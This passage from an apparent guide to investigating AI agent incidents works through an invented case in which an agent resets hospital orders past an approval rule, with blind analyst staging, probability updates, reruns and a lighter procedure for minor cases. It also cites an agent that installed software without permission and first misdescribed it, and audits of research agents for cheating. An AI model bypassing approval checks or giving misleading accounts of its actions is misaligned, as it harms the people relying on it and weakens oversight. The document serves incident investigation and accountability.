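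| Chain of thought | The agent writes that, according to the staff note, imported orders show as confirmed by mistake, so it will reset them | 25% |
| The agent's later explanations | The agent apologises and says it ignored the approval rule | 25% |
| The parties' accounts and the sums at stake | The vendor blames the note. The supplier blames the model and claims £400,000 | 25% |

At the first stage, the analyst records only what happened and is nearly certain of it. Judging the agent's motive without seeing its instructions would be unfair. At the second stage, the analyst sees a rule, an obstacle and a way around it, and reasonably suspects deliberate evasion.

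Staging the evidence can't hide everything. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026) describes a review in which the researchers masked which version of a system had written each text, but the writing sometimes revealed it. Here, the analyst may infer the approval rule from the software's refusal before they are supposed to see it. At the end of each stage, the analyst should guess what the remaining evidence contains, so that readers can judge how well the blinding worked.

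The agent's apology doesn't change the estimate, because the agent wrote it after a manager had told it about the postponed operations. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports a real case in which an agent installed software without permission. The agent first described the event as a technical failure caused by a missing component. In a later structured debrief, it came closer to admitting a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured questions over unprompted reports. But the wording of a question can influence the answer, so investigators should save the exact wording of each question and ask it in more than one way.

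The last stage can still contain useful facts. If the supplier's staff reported that they had corrected the note on Thursday, the analysts would have to find out which version the agent had read. The analysts don't need the size of the claim, because it has no bearing on what the agent knew. They see it only so that the record can show whether it changed their estimates.

### Was the change of mind justified?

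The biggest change came when the first analyst read the chain of thought and lowered their estimate from 75% to 25%. The log records both figures, the passage that prompted the change, and the analyst's reason, that the agent "misunderstood the status field". A reader can use these to check whether the change was justified.

By lowering the estimate from 75% to 25%, the analyst cut the odds that the agent knowingly evaded the rule from 3:1 to 1:3, a factor of nine. This treats the passage as nine times as likely to come from a mistaken agent as from one making excuses, which is too much weight for one sentence, given how many excuses Mythos 5 wrote. If an agent making excuses would write it half as often as a mistaken one, the odds should have fallen only to 3:2, or 60%.

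But the passage also points to evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. The staff note was already in the file, and the action log shows that the agent opened it 11 minutes before changing the first order. Staff had written in the note that imported orders would wrongly appear as confirmed. The agent did not invent its reason, and that justifies a larger change.

However, the note covers only orders that the supplier imported on 3 May. According to the database, 48 of the cancelled orders came from that import, and hospitals placed the other 12 later. The lower estimate is therefore reasonable for the 48 orders but not for the 12, and the analyst should have given two estimates. If the supplier had published only the final 25%, nobody outside the supplier could have found the error.

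The second analyst goes through the same stages without seeing any of this, and puts the chance of knowing evasion at 20% for the imported orders and 55% for the newer ones. The analysts don't negotiate a shared figure. Each can then read the other's work and add a signed comment, but the original estimates stay in the record. If the disagreement affects what anyone has to do, the case manager brings in a third analyst, because nobody can do a blind reading of the same case twice. *AuditBench* (2026) notes the same limit on auditing games with human investigators.

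### Replaying the night

The investigators now test the leading explanations. They restore the saved database on a closed system and restart the agent 20 times for each version, from just before it opened the note. The results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Version | Runs in which the agent reset imported orders | Runs in which it reset newer orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
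| Staff note removed | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Note kept, and each order's date added to the list | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In the reruns without the note, the agent usually asked a manager for approval. If it had been looking for any way past the rule, it should often have found one. Showing the dates protected most of the newer orders, which suggests that the agent had overlooked them, but this result is less conclusive because the dates would also have taken away an excuse. Together, the reruns make a careless mistake the best explanation for all 60 orders.

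Several parties still have something to fix. The supplier wrote a misleading note, the vendor left the dates off the list and let the agent change an order's status, and the developer's model did not look up the missing dates.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent resets the orders in two of 20 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. For 17 of 20, the range is about 62% to 97%. These ranges don't overlap, so the note clearly mattered, but the investigators could not detect a small effect with so few runs. A single rerun would be almost worthless because an agent given identical inputs need not leave identical traces, as Gruber and Hilgert point out.

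Live services are a bigger obstacle. If the agent had emailed a hospital and received a reply, the investigators could not ask the hospital to answer another 60 times. They can replay the original reply as long as the agent sends nearly the same message. Once it does something new, somebody has to invent a response. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model write it, but an unconvincing reply could make the agent suspect a test. The investigators should therefore run the unchanged version first. If the harm never recurs, the replay may be missing something important, and they should not use it to rule out a cause.

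### Publishing the finding

The published report states who chose and paid the investigators, what evidence they saw, who could redact the report, and whether anyone did. Jurkovic and colleagues put a short statement like this at the top of their review of Anthropic's risk report. In it, they also disclosed that Anthropic's comments had led to minor changes in wording and method, but not in the conclusions.

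The supplier's report would also include both analysts' estimates, the log of changes, and a description of the evidence that would overturn the finding. For example, the investigators would reconsider if the logs showed that the agent had looked up the date of a newer order before cancelling it, or if the developer's records showed that training had rewarded the model for getting past approval checks.

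The confidence level should also reflect how much access the investigators had. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign high confidence to conclusions from someone with the model and its training data, medium to those from someone with the deployer's logs, and low to those from someone who can see only the system's behaviour. That is a sensible default, although an investigator with full access can still be biased, and their scheme is untested too.

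Some details can't be made public, because hospital orders may contain personal information. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data meant to protect it. The regulator can keep the full transcript and let another investigator check it in private.

### A shorter version for minor incidents

The full procedure needs at least three people and a lot of computing, which a small firm can't afford every time an agent deletes the wrong file. When the harm is small and reversible, the firm could do this instead:

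1. On the day of the incident, save the transcript, the agent's files and settings, and the name of the model version. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes among the logs worth having.
2. Ask someone who did not set up or supervise the agent to read the actions and instructions without the chain of thought, then write down the likely causes and a confidence level.
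3. Show that person the chain of thought and the agent's explanations, and record any change of mind.
4. Give the same file to a fresh copy of a model from a different developer, without the person's finding. Ask what happened, not what the agent did wrong.
5. Move to the full procedure if the two readings disagree about the cause, if either suggests that the agent knowingly broke a rule, or if the incident harmed anyone outside the firm.

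Some experimental evidence supports using a model as the second reader. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), models from three developers audited 40 runs by research agents for cheating and agreed that all were clean. They also caught the cheating in all five runs where the researchers already knew about it, and people confirmed the reports. But the auditors' instructions described the kinds of cheating the researchers had found in those five runs, and a firm investigating an unfamiliar failure can't give its model such a description.

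If the transcript is confidential, the firm could run an open-weight model on its own computers, though a weaker model may miss more.

The shorter version also lets the firm decide which incidents are minor, and a firm that wants to avoid an outside investigation will be tempted to classify too many that way. A regulator could select one in 20 of the incidents classified as minor at random and pay for the full procedure on each. Comparing the two sets of findings would also show how often the shorter version gets the cause wrong.
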